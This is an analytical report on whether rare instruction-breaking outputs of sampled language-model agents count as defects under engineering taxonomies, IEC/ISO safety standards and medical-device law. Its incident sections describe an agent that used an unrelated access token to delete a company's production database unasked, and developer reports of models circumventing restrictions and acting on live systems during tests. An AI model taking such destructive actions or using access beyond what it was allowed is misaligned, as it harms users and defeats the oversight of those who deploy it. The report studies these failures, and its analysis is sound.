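# When an unexpected output from a stochastic model counts as a defect in law and engineering

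## How a model that samples its outputs comes to break an instruction

A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, and in ordinary use it picks each piece partly by chance. Engineers call a model run this way stochastic because its output is drawn from a probability distribution, so the same input can give different outputs. Companies now use these models to build agents, programs that can read files, run commands and send messages as well as write text, and they steer those agents with instructions in plain language. An agent follows its instructions nearly all the time, but occasionally it breaks one even though nobody has changed the software and every part of it ran as designed.

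Lawyers and engineers have not settled whether such an output counts as a defect. They have long experience with other products that fail at a known rate, such as medical tests and contraceptives, and several rules for deciding when a failure makes a product defective. Applying any of those rules to a language model requires some knowledge of how the model generates its next word.

### From scores to a drawn token

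A model's vocabulary consists of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step, the model computes a score for every token, given all the text so far. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) uses a toy customer-service agent with only four tokens in its vocabulary to show what happens next. Given a refund request, the agent assigns scores of 2.5 to looking up the order, 1.35 to escalating the case, 1.0 to asking a question and −1.0 to denying the request.

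A formula called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each score, which makes every number positive, and divides each result by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the temperature setting, which for now equals 1. The four exponentials are 12.182, 3.857, 2.718 and 0.368. They add up to 19.125, so the agent has a 63.7% probability of looking up the order and a 1.9% probability of denying the request, or about one time in fifty. To choose a token, the software lays the four probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, generates a pseudo-random number in that range, and picks the token whose segment contains the number. The software adds the chosen token to the text, the model scores the whole vocabulary again, and the cycle repeats until the output is complete.

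Temperature changes how much the draw matters. A low value widens the gaps between the scores before the softmax does its work, and a high value narrows them. With the same four scores, Hydari and Iqbal get these probabilities:

| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate | Ask a question | Deny request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
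| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

Many services also discard the least likely tokens before drawing one. They keep only the k most probable tokens (top-k sampling) or the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities together reach a set total (top-p sampling).

At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software treats that setting as a special case and takes the highest-scoring token. Even without a random draw, the same prompt often gives different answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which an open model, Qwen3-235B, received the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different completions. All 1,000 outputs matched for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens and 8 gave it as New York City, and the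 texts diverged further after that.

The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0, but if it does the subtraction first, it returns 0.1. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the chips sum numbers in a different order for different batches, which shifts the last digits of the scores and can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher. The arithmetic contains no randomness, but a user cannot see or control the other traffic, so the effect looks random to them.

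Thinking Machines eliminated this variation by rewriting the relevant routines so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, and all 1,000 completions came out identical. The new routines were slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42. Sampling itself is also repeatable, because the "random" numbers come from a deterministic algorithm. Anyone who has kept the starting value, the exact input, the software version and the rest of the conditions can in principle replay a run, which could help them later establish what an agent did and why.

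In a chatbot, most of this variation is harmless because a different token usually changes only the phrasing. An agent's output, however, goes to other software as a command. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a database query that selects customers whose status is "active" in one run and "active" or "pending" in another. The queries differ by only a few tokens but return different sets of customers. The agent then plans its next step from the result, so an early difference can grow.

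### What "unexpected" can mean

People call an output unexpected when it is improbable (the model assigned it a low probability), unintended (the model's developer was trying to train the model to do something else), or unwanted by the user. Arguments about defects go wrong when they switch between these three separate meanings.

An output can have one of these properties without the others. The toy agent's refund denial is improbable, yet it may be the correct decision under the shop's policy. An agent that stops to ask permission for each of 300 deletions may be doing exactly what its developer intended while frustrating its user. Behaviour can also be unintended but common, as when a developer finds in testing that in two runs out of five a model does something nobody meant it to do.

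Improbability alone is a poor guide to whether an output is a defect. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible continuations of 20 tokens, so nearly every specific paragraph a model writes was extremely improbable beforehand. A probability is informative only after someone defines which outputs to group together, such as every run in which an agent deletes a file without asking. The violation rate is the share of runs, under stated conditions, that break a given instruction.

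A model's output can be judged against at least three standards, each set by a different party. Developers publish rules for how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The deployer, the person or company that uses the model in a product, adds a configuration made up of standing instructions that the model receives before every task, a list of tools, and sometimes technical permissions. The third standard is the user's request.

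An output can be judged against the user's request, the deployer's configuration and the developer's rules, and it can meet one of these standards while breaking another. Suppose a user tells an agent to tidy a folder, the deployer's configuration requires the agent to ask before deleting anything, and the agent deletes forty duplicates without asking. The user may be happy, but the agent has still broken the deployer's rule. Whether it has also broken the developer's rules depends on what they say about following deployers. Each standard is also a different statement, made by a different party to a different audience, which matters a great deal when someone seeks compensation.

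### The file agent

A hypothetical AI agent, the file agent, manages documents on a company's computers. Its configuration includes the instruction never to delete anything without asking, but in 1 run in 20,000 it deletes something without asking.

Sampling could produce that figure if the outcome depended on a single token, with which the agent began either a question to the user or a delete command. At temperature 1, a 1-in-20,000 chance of the delete command means that its score is about 9.9 points below the question's. Halving the temperature would reduce the chance to roughly 1 in 400 million, while doubling it would raise the chance to about 1 in 142. A top-p cut-off of 99% would remove the delete command from the options.

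Lowering the temperature is nearly a complete remedy in this toy case, but it works only where asking has the higher score. In some situations, such as when a folder has an odd name or an error message is confusing, the delete command may score higher, and temperature zero then makes the deletion certain. An agent that does no sampling can therefore still have a violation rate of 1 in 20,000, which measures how often such situations occur.

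At a rate of one unauthorised deletion per 20,000 runs, whatever the cause, a million runs will produce about 50 deletions. A customer who makes 2,000 runs has a 1 − (1 − 1/20,000)²⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, chance of at least one. The developer can therefore be nearly sure that some customers will lose files, even though each small customer can reasonably expect not to.

To support a claim that an agent breaks an instruction in no more than 1 in 20,000 runs, at 95% confidence, a developer needs about 60,000 runs without a violation. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000, the probability of seeing no violations in n runs would be (1 − 1/20,000)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when n reaches about 60,000. An agent with exactly that rate would average three violations in 60,000 runs and fail the test 19 times out of 20, so an agent needs a much lower rate to pass reliably. A single violation during the test raises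 the number of runs needed to about 95,000. A buyer who tries an agent with a rate of 1 in 20,000 only 1,000 times has a 95% chance of seeing no violations, and so learns very little from the trial.

### Why one number is not enough

These calculations assume that every run has the same independent chance of a violation, but one customer's runs share a configuration, a set of files, a model version and a style of request. If the file agent never misbehaves in the set-ups of 199 customers in 200, but deletes without asking in 1 run in 100 in the remaining customer's set-up, the average across all customers is still 1 in 20,000. But the chance that a given customer sees a violation in 2,000 runs is now 0.5% instead of 9.5%, and the customer with the faulty set-up can expect about twenty. A developer who tested only the first kind of set-up would find no violations, however many runs they did.

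Something similar happened at Anthropic in 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the company's search for cases in which its models had acted against real systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The search found four incidents, or about one in 120 million transcripts. All four arose in evaluations built by the same outside partner, and in one incident the model did the same thing in four separate runs. The behaviour was therefore not rare given the wrong set-up, and the overall rate is close to meaningless.

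Changing the context does not always change the behaviour. In its September 2026 assessment of its models' cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, and the model still took offensive actions. The company judged such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to carry out a cyberattack. That seems plausible, but a judgement about contexts is no substitute for a measured rate.

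Published rates depend just as much on conditions. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarises the system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model) for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview of 2026. In tests of coding sessions, Mythos Preview behaved destructively 18–25% of the time, compared with 40–48% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Those tests used prefilled transcripts, in which the testers supplied the opening of the session and the model continued it, so a run can start close to destructive behaviour before the model has produced anything. On another test in the same card, Mythos Preview failed 0.8% of the time and the older Claude Opus 4.5 failed 25.0%. In its monitoring, Anthropic found circumvention of restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses from the model).

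These figures cover different behaviours, so their ratios are not meaningful. They do suggest that the file agent's rate of 1 in 20,000 is a realistic figure to discuss, since it is below the upper limit that monitoring found. But the risk depends on whether the rate is per completion or per run. An agent may produce dozens of completions in one run, and if each had a 1-in-20,000 chance of a violation, a run of 50 would go wrong about 1 time in 400. An agent described only as "99.99% reliable" could therefore be very safe or rather dangerous, depending on what is being counted. Monitoring also counts only the violations it detects.

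### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent did to a real company roughly what the file agent does in the hypothetical. The company, PocketOS, makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for safe testing, when it ran into a mismatched credential. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to send the cloud provider, Railway, a command deleting a storage volume. The volume held the live database, and the whole operation took nine seconds.

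By Crane's account, Railway kept its volume backups in the same volume as the data, so the backups were lost too, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers came to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of those customers. Crane spent the day helping clients rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, put the outage at more than 30 hours and reported that Crane later confirmed the data had been recovered. Railway also told Live Science that the data had been recovered, according to *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

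Crane writes that two sets of rules applied, Cursor's own system rules and the project rules that PocketOS had written for its code, and that both failed. The system rule in Crane's account bans "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly asks for them. Git is a tool for tracking versions of code, but the agent deleted the database through a web request to Railway. The rule's literal wording therefore did not cover the deletion, though its purpose plainly did. The other rule in the account bans guessing, and the agent seems to have broken it by acting on an unchecked assumption that the volume belonged only to staging. Anyone trying to show that an instruction was violated would have to choose between its wording and its purpose before counting violations.

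Four parties share responsibility for the loss. The model took the decisive steps when it searched for a token, made an assumption about staging, and issued the delete command. Behaviour of this kind was already publicly known. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* had covered a February 2026 report in which Anthropic said that Opus 4.6 sometimes took risky actions without asking for permission and, in internal pilot use, had aggressively acquired authentication tokens.

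Cursor had put its rules into text for the model to read. Its documentation also advertised guardrails that could stop destructive commands, but nothing stopped this one. Crane complains that system prompts, the standing instructions at the top of a session, are "advisory, not enforcing". That accurately describes the mechanism explained above, since a written instruction changes the scores without removing the delete command from the vocabulary.

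Railway's software deleted the volume immediately, with no confirmation step. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives the company's account, which is that the request carried a valid token and the system treated it like any other. A person who deleted the same volume through Railway's web dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it. In *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about another customer's deletion eleven days before the PocketOS one, a Railway employee points to documentation stating that deletion by this route is permanent. The provider's component therefore met its specification, and the dispute is over whether that specification was any good, a distinction that matters in engineers' definitions of malfunction.

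PocketOS had left a powerful token in a file the agent could read. Crane answers that the token was for managing web domains, that Railway gave no warning that the token could do more, and that Railway's tokens could not be limited. Abdelwahab disputes the last point and lists narrower types of token that were available. He concedes, however, that the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious and led people to grant more access than they needed. Abdelwahab also writes that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface, and that the company keeps separate disaster backups off site. Railway recovered the data and has since given every deletion the 48-hour delay.

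Any one of a narrower token, a 48-hour delay, a confirmation step, or a question from the agent would have prevented the loss. Sampling may have contributed, or the model may have scored deletion highest in that situation and would have done the same in every rerun. Nobody has published a replay that would show which explanation is right.

The agent's "confession" is not evidence of what caused the deletion either. When Crane asked for a reason, the agent listed the rules it had broken, admitted to guessing and took the blame. Many news reports treated this reply as an explanation. But the reply was also sampled text, and its input included the rules, the record of the deletion and an angry user's question. Live Science notes that models generate such statements from patterns in their training data and the conversation so far, and that agents can tend to appease the user. The reply may well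 describe correctly what happened, since the agent had the session record to draw on, but so could an apology written by somebody who had only read the log.

### Anthropic's October report

The PocketOS accident happened to a customer, and the facts came mainly from two companies that blamed each other. Anthropic, the model's developer, published its own evidence in October. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude, during tests or the company's own work, took actions on real systems that it should not have. For example, it submitted a sensitive form on a live website and got around restrictions on data and on its own tools. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified the agencies and described the real-world impact as minimal.

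The title uses "unintended", which is the developer's sense of "unexpected" and does not indicate how probable the behaviour was. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. Railway had taken a similar step in April when it added a delay to deletions. Both companies limited what a bad sample could affect, because lowering the violation rate takes longer and is harder to verify.

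Crane wrote that PocketOS had contacted legal counsel, and a lawyer assessing such a loss could consult several bodies of rules. Product liability law is meant to compensate people when a defective product injures them or damages their property. Warranty law holds a supplier to its promises about what it sold, and to certain promises that the law adds. Safety standards are meant to prevent the harm by setting out how engineers should look for hazards and how far they should reduce them before a product goes into use.

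## What engineers mean by fault, failure and malfunction

Railway's software deleted the PocketOS volume as Railway had documented, but PocketOS still lost its database. Whether anything malfunctioned depends on the definition, and engineers have several. The most general come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004) by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, who wanted specialists in different kinds of computer failure to share a vocabulary.

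### Fault, error and failure

In this vocabulary, a system's function is what its makers intend it to do, and its service is what its users see it do. Service is correct when it carries out the function, and a failure is an event in which the service departs from correct service. An error is a wrong part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error.

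Suppose a payroll program contains a line of code that miscounts the days in February in leap years. The line is a fault, and it stays dormant until the next leap year, when it puts a wrong number into the computer's memory. That number is an error. If the program then prints a wrong payslip, that is a failure, but if a later check catches the number first, no failure occurs.

The chain continues because a component's failure acts as a fault in the system that contains it. Whether that system then fails depends on what protection its designers put around the component. Avižienis and colleagues measure one system's trust in another by how little it does to tolerate the other's failures, and they describe this trust as "perhaps unthinking or unwilling". By that measure, the people who connected the PocketOS agent to live infrastructure placed almost complete trust in the model, since there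 was no safeguard between its delete command and the database.

The paper defines a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, so an investigator has to decide how far back to look. For the file agent, the fault could be the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the temperature setting, the wording of the configuration, or the decision to give the agent a delete command at all. Some of these were deliberate, and the taxonomy includes deliberate faults without malice. Such faults usually come from trade-offs over performance, convenience or cost, and developers often recognise them as faults only after the system has behaved unacceptably.

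A fault also doesn't have to be reproducible. Engineers call a fault solid if they can reproduce the conditions that activate it, and elusive if they cannot do so systematically. According to Avižienis and colleagues, most of the faults left in large, complex software are elusive, because they depend on rare combinations of internal state and external requests. Programmers were used to intermittent failures long before anyone sampled text from a language model. If the file agent deletes something without asking on Monday but asks first on Tuesday, its behavior on Tuesday is not evidence that it is free of faults.

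### When the specification is wrong or missing

A written specification only describes the function, and it can do so badly. A service can therefore comply with every line of its specification and still fail because the specification is at fault. The specification may omit something, or it may contain a wrong assumption, an inconsistency or a typing error. Cursor's rule against destructive git commands looks like a case of omission, since its wording did not cover the agent's web request. Railway's instant deletion is a harder case because Railway may have intended it. The company's later decision to delay every deletion by 48 hours suggests that it came to think the old specification inadequate, but a company can also improve a specification that was already sound.

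The paper accepts that, under this approach, people may recognise a failure only afterwards, from its consequences, and that failures "can be subjective and disputable". A supplier could fairly object that a disappointed customer can always say the function was something other than what the document described. Engineers need the document partly for that reason and partly because they cannot test a product against intentions that nobody wrote down. But if the document were the only standard, a supplier could avoid all failures by specifying very little.

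The taxonomy also distinguishes a service failure from a dependability failure, which occurs when a system's service failures are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. The acceptable frequency and severity belong in a separate specification, which also names the expected faults and the conditions of use. Avižienis and colleagues give an example from a project to replace American air traffic control systems. The original requirements allowed complete outages of 3 seconds a year, and a new contract in 1994 allowed 5 minutes a year. A one-minute outage would be a service failure under either version, but a dependability failure only under the 3-second limit.

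On these definitions, each unauthorised deletion by the file agent is a service failure, because the agent's function included asking first. Nobody can judge whether the agent is undependable until someone specifies what rate and kind of deletion is acceptable. Severity matters as much as frequency. The taxonomy would class the loss of one duplicate file as a minor failure, because the harm is about equal to the value of the agent's help. Losing a customer database can do thousands of times more harm, which makes the failure catastrophic even though the model issued the same command.

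### Random and systematic failures

Industrial safety engineers also classify failures by how they can be prevented. Their general standard, IEC 61508 from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers safety functions that run on electronics or software. A safety function brings equipment to a safe state or keeps it there, for example by cutting off the fuel to an overheating boiler. The standard's 2010 definition of failure, which the textbook chapter *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* reproduces, includes operation "in any way other than as required". The standard classifies every failure as either a random hardware failure or a systematic failure.

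Random hardware failures come from wear and similar physical processes. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997), an early draft of the definitions, explains that equipment with many components fails at predictable rates but unpredictable times. Nobody knows when a particular relay will stick, but a manufacturer with records of a million relays can give the probability that one will stick this year. Engineers put that probability into their safety calculations and replace the relay when it sticks.

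A systematic failure is "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or something similar can eliminate it, so replacing a unit with an identical one does not help. IEC lists human error in the safety requirements and in software design among the typical causes.

Software failures are classed as systematic because software does not wear out. Any fault dates from the design and is present in every copy, so reinstalling the software restores the fault. According to the standards bodies' own history, engineers concentrated on random hardware failures before computers took over safety functions, and the growth of software shifted their attention to mistakes in development. *Random versus Systematic Failures*, by the safety consultancy exida, explains that the committee counts random failures in the probability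 analysis but excludes systematic ones because a change could fix a systematic failure permanently. The standard therefore guards against systematic failures through careful development, with reviews, tests and coding rules.

The chapter on modes of operation rejects some engineers' conclusion that statistics have no place in the study of software failures. A program that fails on a particular input will fail on it every time, but the inputs arrive unpredictably, so the failures do too. The file agent's deletions at temperature zero, which odd folder names set off, are an example.

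The premise of that argument does not hold for a sampled model, which can fail on an input once and handle it correctly the next thousand times. Counting the starting value of the random number generator as part of the input makes the premise true again, but this helps a designer very little. A designer who finds that a folder name triggers deletions has evidence of something that needs fixing, but one who finds an unlucky starting value learns only the probability of a deletion, which was already known.

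Even hardware failures were hard to classify as either random or systematic. Analog Devices' *Are All Random Failures Systematic?* considers noise in a sensor's measurements. The noise looks purely random and has a predictable size, but an engineer could have avoided the problem by choosing a quieter sensor, which makes it nearly systematic by definition. Temperature is a similar design choice. *Random Failure*, a lexicon entry from the International Association of Drilling Contractors (IADC), defines the term more broadly. It includes human slips caused by tiredness or inattention, and requires only that the rate or the probability per demand may be predictable. The file agent's deletions would count as random failures under that definition, but not under IEC 61508, which reserves the term for hardware.

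The classification has practical effects because the standard attaches numbers to safety functions. A function must meet one of four safety integrity levels, with 4 the most demanding:

| Level | Dangerous failures per demand (functions in rare use) | Dangerous failures per hour (functions in frequent or constant use) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |
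| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |

If asking before deletion were a safety function and every run were a demand on it, the file agent's violation rate of 1 in 20,000 would fall in the band for level 4. But if only one run in a hundred reaches a point where deletion is an option, the rate per demand is 1 in 200, which is level 2. For a busy agent, the standard's limits on failures per hour apply instead. At ten runs an hour, the agent would average one violation every 2,000 hours, which is fifty times the maximum rate allowed for level 1. Whatever the measured rate, the software qualifies for a level only if it has also gone through the development process that the standard requires.

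### A missed pedestrian under two standards

Carmakers faced the problem of working equipment doing the wrong thing before the makers of language models did, and they have one standard for malfunctions and another for this problem. ISO 26262, which adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles, covers hazards from malfunctioning behaviour, meaning a failure or unintended behaviour judged against the design intent. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has failed but the intended function, or its performance, is not good enough for the situation. Engineers call this a functional insufficiency and the circumstance that exposes it a triggering condition.

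Imagine a car with a camera and a neural network that detects pedestrians. On a rainy evening, the car fails to brake for a woman who is crossing the road under a large umbrella. There are at least four possible explanations:

| Why the car did not brake | Kind of cause | Standard | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A corroded connector cut off the camera | Random hardware failure | ISO 26262 | Detect the lost signal, stop safely, replace the part |
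| A coding mistake discarded some of the images | Systematic failure | ISO 26262 | Correct the code |
| Nobody had listed people under umbrellas among the things to detect | Insufficient specification | ISO 21448 | Extend the specification and the training data |
| The list included them, but the network often misses them in rain | Insufficient performance | ISO 21448 | Retrain, add another sensor, or rule out automated driving in rain |

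If the cause is the corroded connector or the coding mistake, an engineer will find a mismatch between the car and its design. In the other two explanations, the car matches its design, but the design is inadequate. UL Solutions' *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence* describes a similar case, in which the training data contained no examples of a certain kind of animal. The animal's appearance on the road is the triggering condition, and it reveals an insufficient specification.

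The line between the standards is less firm than the table suggests, because it depends on how the design intent is worded. If the intent was "the car detects pedestrians", every miss is a departure from it, and the network's weakness in rain starts to look like a malfunction. If the intent was "the network detects at least 99.9% of pedestrians in the test set", a miss on the road may be consistent with it. A manufacturer could therefore move a miss from one standard to the other by rewording the intent. It would gain little in safety terms, because engineers have to deal with the hazard under either standard. A similar question matters more in law, because a product's departure from its intended design can make its manufacturer liable without any proof of carelessness.

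### Standards for learned components

Standards written for software that engineers derive from a specification are hard to apply to a learned component, because nobody writes it line by line. ISO and the IEC addressed this in a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India has adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report gives guidance and notes that established safety standards did not cover AI and that some forbade it.

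TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I covers technology that engineers can develop and review under existing safety standards. Class II technology needs extra methods, which can be found. For Class III, no known methods reduced risk enough when the report came out. One product can contain technology from several classes. The ordinary code that runs a neural network may be in Class I, while the deep learning model itself is more likely to be in Class II or III.

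The report also describes vagueness as a safety problem. AI projects often begin with vague goals, and since the definition of a safety function depends on the specification, a vague specification makes it hard even to say how much safety is tolerable. TR 5469 also observes that AI models are often deterministic but their outputs seem probabilistic, because their surroundings are too complex for anyone to check every case. It describes a fairly new approach in which engineers extend to AI the statistical assumptions they already use for random hardware failures and for software with a long record of use. This approach would move a learned component partly out of the systematic group, at least in calculations.

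The counterpart for cars is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, published in December 2024. It keeps the two-part division by extending ISO 26262 to cover an AI system's malfunctions and ISO 21448 to cover its functional insufficiencies. Its scope lists "output insufficiencies" separately from systematic errors and random hardware errors, so a learned component's bad output has its own category. ISO concedes that AI is too varied and changes too fast for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. Manufacturers must instead make an assurance argument, a reasoned case with evidence that the AI in a particular vehicle is safe enough.

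The general standards are still in development. TR 5469's successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is to contain requirements as well as guidance, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. Its worked examples, part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, were at the committee-draft stage when comments closed in April 2026. Voting on the third edition of IEC 61508's general requirements, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), closed on 13 November 2026, and the edition was still listed as in development afterwards. The draft that the British standards body BSI released for comment, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, applies the standard to Class I software, and to Class II software in combination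 with TS 22440. It excludes Class III software, though the safety integrity levels can still apply to the hardware that runs it. If that scope is adopted, the main safety standard will cover some learned components, but only in combination with a second document.

### The file agent's deletion

These standards are mainly about injury and damage to the environment. BSI's draft allows the use of IEC 61508 to protect equipment or products, but lost files are some distance from a boiler explosion, so applying the standards to the file agent is an analogy. With that allowance, the deletion fits the schemes as follows:

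| Scheme | Classification of the deletion | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Avižienis and colleagues | A service failure every time | Nothing about the rate, which decides only whether there is also a dependability failure |
| IEC 61508 | A systematic failure, as with all software | A definition of random failure that extends beyond hardware |
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctioning behaviour, if the design intent was that the agent always asks | A design intent that allowed for lapses |
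| ISO 21448 | A functional insufficiency, if the designers knowingly used a model that only usually complies | Discovery of a coding mistake or broken part |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | An output insufficiency | The same discovery |

The table omits TR 5469 because its classes describe technologies, and a language model would probably be in Class II or III whether or not it had ever deleted anything. But the report also covers ordinary safety functions that protect against AI-controlled equipment, which suggests treating the agent as equipment of that kind. Suppose a permission check outside the model blocks any deletion that the user has not approved. The check is now the safety function, and each unapproved deletion the model attempts is a demand on it. The model's violation rate is unchanged, but it is now the demand rate for the check. If the check fails independently in 1 demand in 1,000, an unauthorised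 deletion gets through once in 20 million runs.

When no guard exists, the deletion in many ways fits the description of a systematic failure that appears at random. Its cause lies in weights, instructions and settings that the developer and deployer chose. Every copy of the agent shares that cause, and restarting the agent does not remove it. However, a systematic failure is supposed to have a definite cause that a modification can eliminate, and there may be no such modification to the model. Retraining it, rewording its instructions or lowering its temperature changes the violation rate without reliably bringing it to zero. A permission check can eliminate the deletion, and the definition does include design changes of that kind. The label therefore suits the complete agent, with its tools and permissions, much better than it suits the model inside.

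Functional insufficiency is a more natural category for the model. The sampler drew from the distribution it was given, no part broke, and the model's compliance was not good enough for a job with irreversible commands. The remedies in ISO 21448 also suit it: improving the performance, restricting the use, or adding another safeguard. But the category risks being too broad. If a learned component functions as intended whatever it outputs, it can never malfunction unless the hardware or the surrounding code breaks, and an explicit instruction never to delete without asking has no effect on the classification. The umbrella example also had a triggering condition that engineers could look for, whereas the file agent may handle exactly the same request correctly 19,999 times, which leaves them with no circumstance to add to the specification or the training data. An engineer can reply that erratic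 compliance is itself poor performance. That seems right, but it stretches a concept designed for cars that misread their surroundings.

An unauthorised deletion is a failure even at a rate as low as 1 in 20,000, because it departs from what the agent was there to do. A developer might argue that nothing failed, since no requirement ruled out that rate. The developer would be right that perfect reliability does not exist. IEC 61508 does not let anyone claim that a rarely used safety function does better than one dangerous failure in 100,000 demands, and an instruction containing the word "never" cannot be a reliability target in that sense. But whether a failure occurred is a separate question from whether there were too many. A one-minute outage of the air traffic system would still have been an outage under the contract that allowed five. If nobody stated an acceptable failure rate, the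 specification is incomplete, and the omission does not permit the deletions.

The developer's position is stronger if its requirement differed from the deployer's. Suppose the developer had specified that the model should follow such instructions in at least 99.99% of runs. With 1 violation in 20,000 runs, the model complies 99.995% of the time and meets that requirement. The deployer then put the model into an agent that was required to ask every time, and added no check on deletions. The agent failed although the model performed within its specification, and the fault was the decision to rely on the model alone to meet the agent's stricter requirement. The developer can use this defence only if it wrote down the 99.99% figure beforehand.

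## When an error rate is part of the specification

The maker of a diagnostic test must state how often the test is wrong before selling it. No test for an infection catches every case, so the maker publishes the test's sensitivity (the share of infected people it detects) and specificity (the share of uninfected people it clears). Regulators call such figures the test's declared performance. A model developer needs a similar figure to argue that an occasional violation is within specification, and the rules on medical devices show how much protection such a figure gives.

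### False results in diagnostic tests

Manufacturers in the European Union must report serious incidents involving their devices to national authorities. Under the older device laws, the main guide to which incidents to report was the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on a Medical Devices Vigilance System* (2013). An incident had to meet three conditions: an "event" had happened, the device was a suspected cause, and the event had led, or might have led, to a death or a serious deterioration in someone's health.

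One kind of event was a malfunction, which the Commission defined as a device's failure to perform in line with its intended purpose when used as instructed. This definition leaves it unclear whether a missed infection is a malfunction, since the maker intended the test to find infections but also announced that it would miss some. The Commission therefore added a rule for diagnostic tests. If a wrong result could lead to a decision that put the patient's life in immediate danger, or could cause death or severe disability, every false result was an event. For all other tests, a false result was an event only if it fell "outside the declared performance of the test".

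Suppose a laboratory uses a test with a declared sensitivity of 98% on 1,000 infected people. The test should miss about 20 of them, and those 20 wrong results are consistent with what its maker declared. If it misses 30, the laboratory has reason to doubt the declaration, because a test with 98% sensitivity would miss 30 or more only about 2% of the time. But nobody can tell which ten misses were the excess, because each miss looks the same as the others.

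Some declarations apply to each result. If the maker of a blood sugar meter states that its readings are never more than 20% off, one reading that is 25% off breaches the statement. An instruction never to delete anything without asking also applies to each action, so one unapproved deletion breaks it. A statement that an agent follows that instruction in 19,999 of 20,000 runs is a declared rate, and one unapproved deletion is consistent with it.

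Article 82 of the European Union's current law, *Regulation (EU) 2017/746* (2017), exempts "expected erroneous results" from the duty to report serious incidents if the maker has clearly documented and quantified them in both the product information and the technical file. The maker must still monitor how often these errors occur and, under Article 83, *Trend reporting*, report any significant increase over the stated performance.

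Article 82 has the same wording for every test, so even a life-threatening error can now qualify for the exemption. The 2013 guidelines did not allow this. As a safeguard, the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG) advises that a test's benefits in normal use must outweigh the potential for erroneous results, according to RAPS's *MDCG adds four questions to vigilance terms guidance*. The MDCG's draft guidance on trend reporting also calls for a systematic review of all expected erroneous results.

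The 2013 guidelines had a similar exemption for the side effects of devices, but only if the maker had named the side effect in the labelling and assessed its risk before the incident. Clinicians also had to know the effect well enough to predict it, and it had to be acceptable given the benefit to the patient. In one of the Commission's examples, a defibrillator gives a patient a second-degree burn during an emergency. The maker need not report the burn if it had warned of such burns, had accepted the risk in its assessment, and the burns were occurring no more often than its records specified. A maker without such records could not later claim that the burn was expected.

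Section 803.3 of the US federal rules on reporting medical device problems defines a malfunction as a device's failure "to meet its performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended". The University of Texas Medical Branch's *Medical Device Failure or Malfunction Policy Term Definition* repeats this wording. The performance specifications include every claim in the device's labelling, so a maker that claims 98% sensitivity on its label cannot rely on an internal engineering document that required only 95%.

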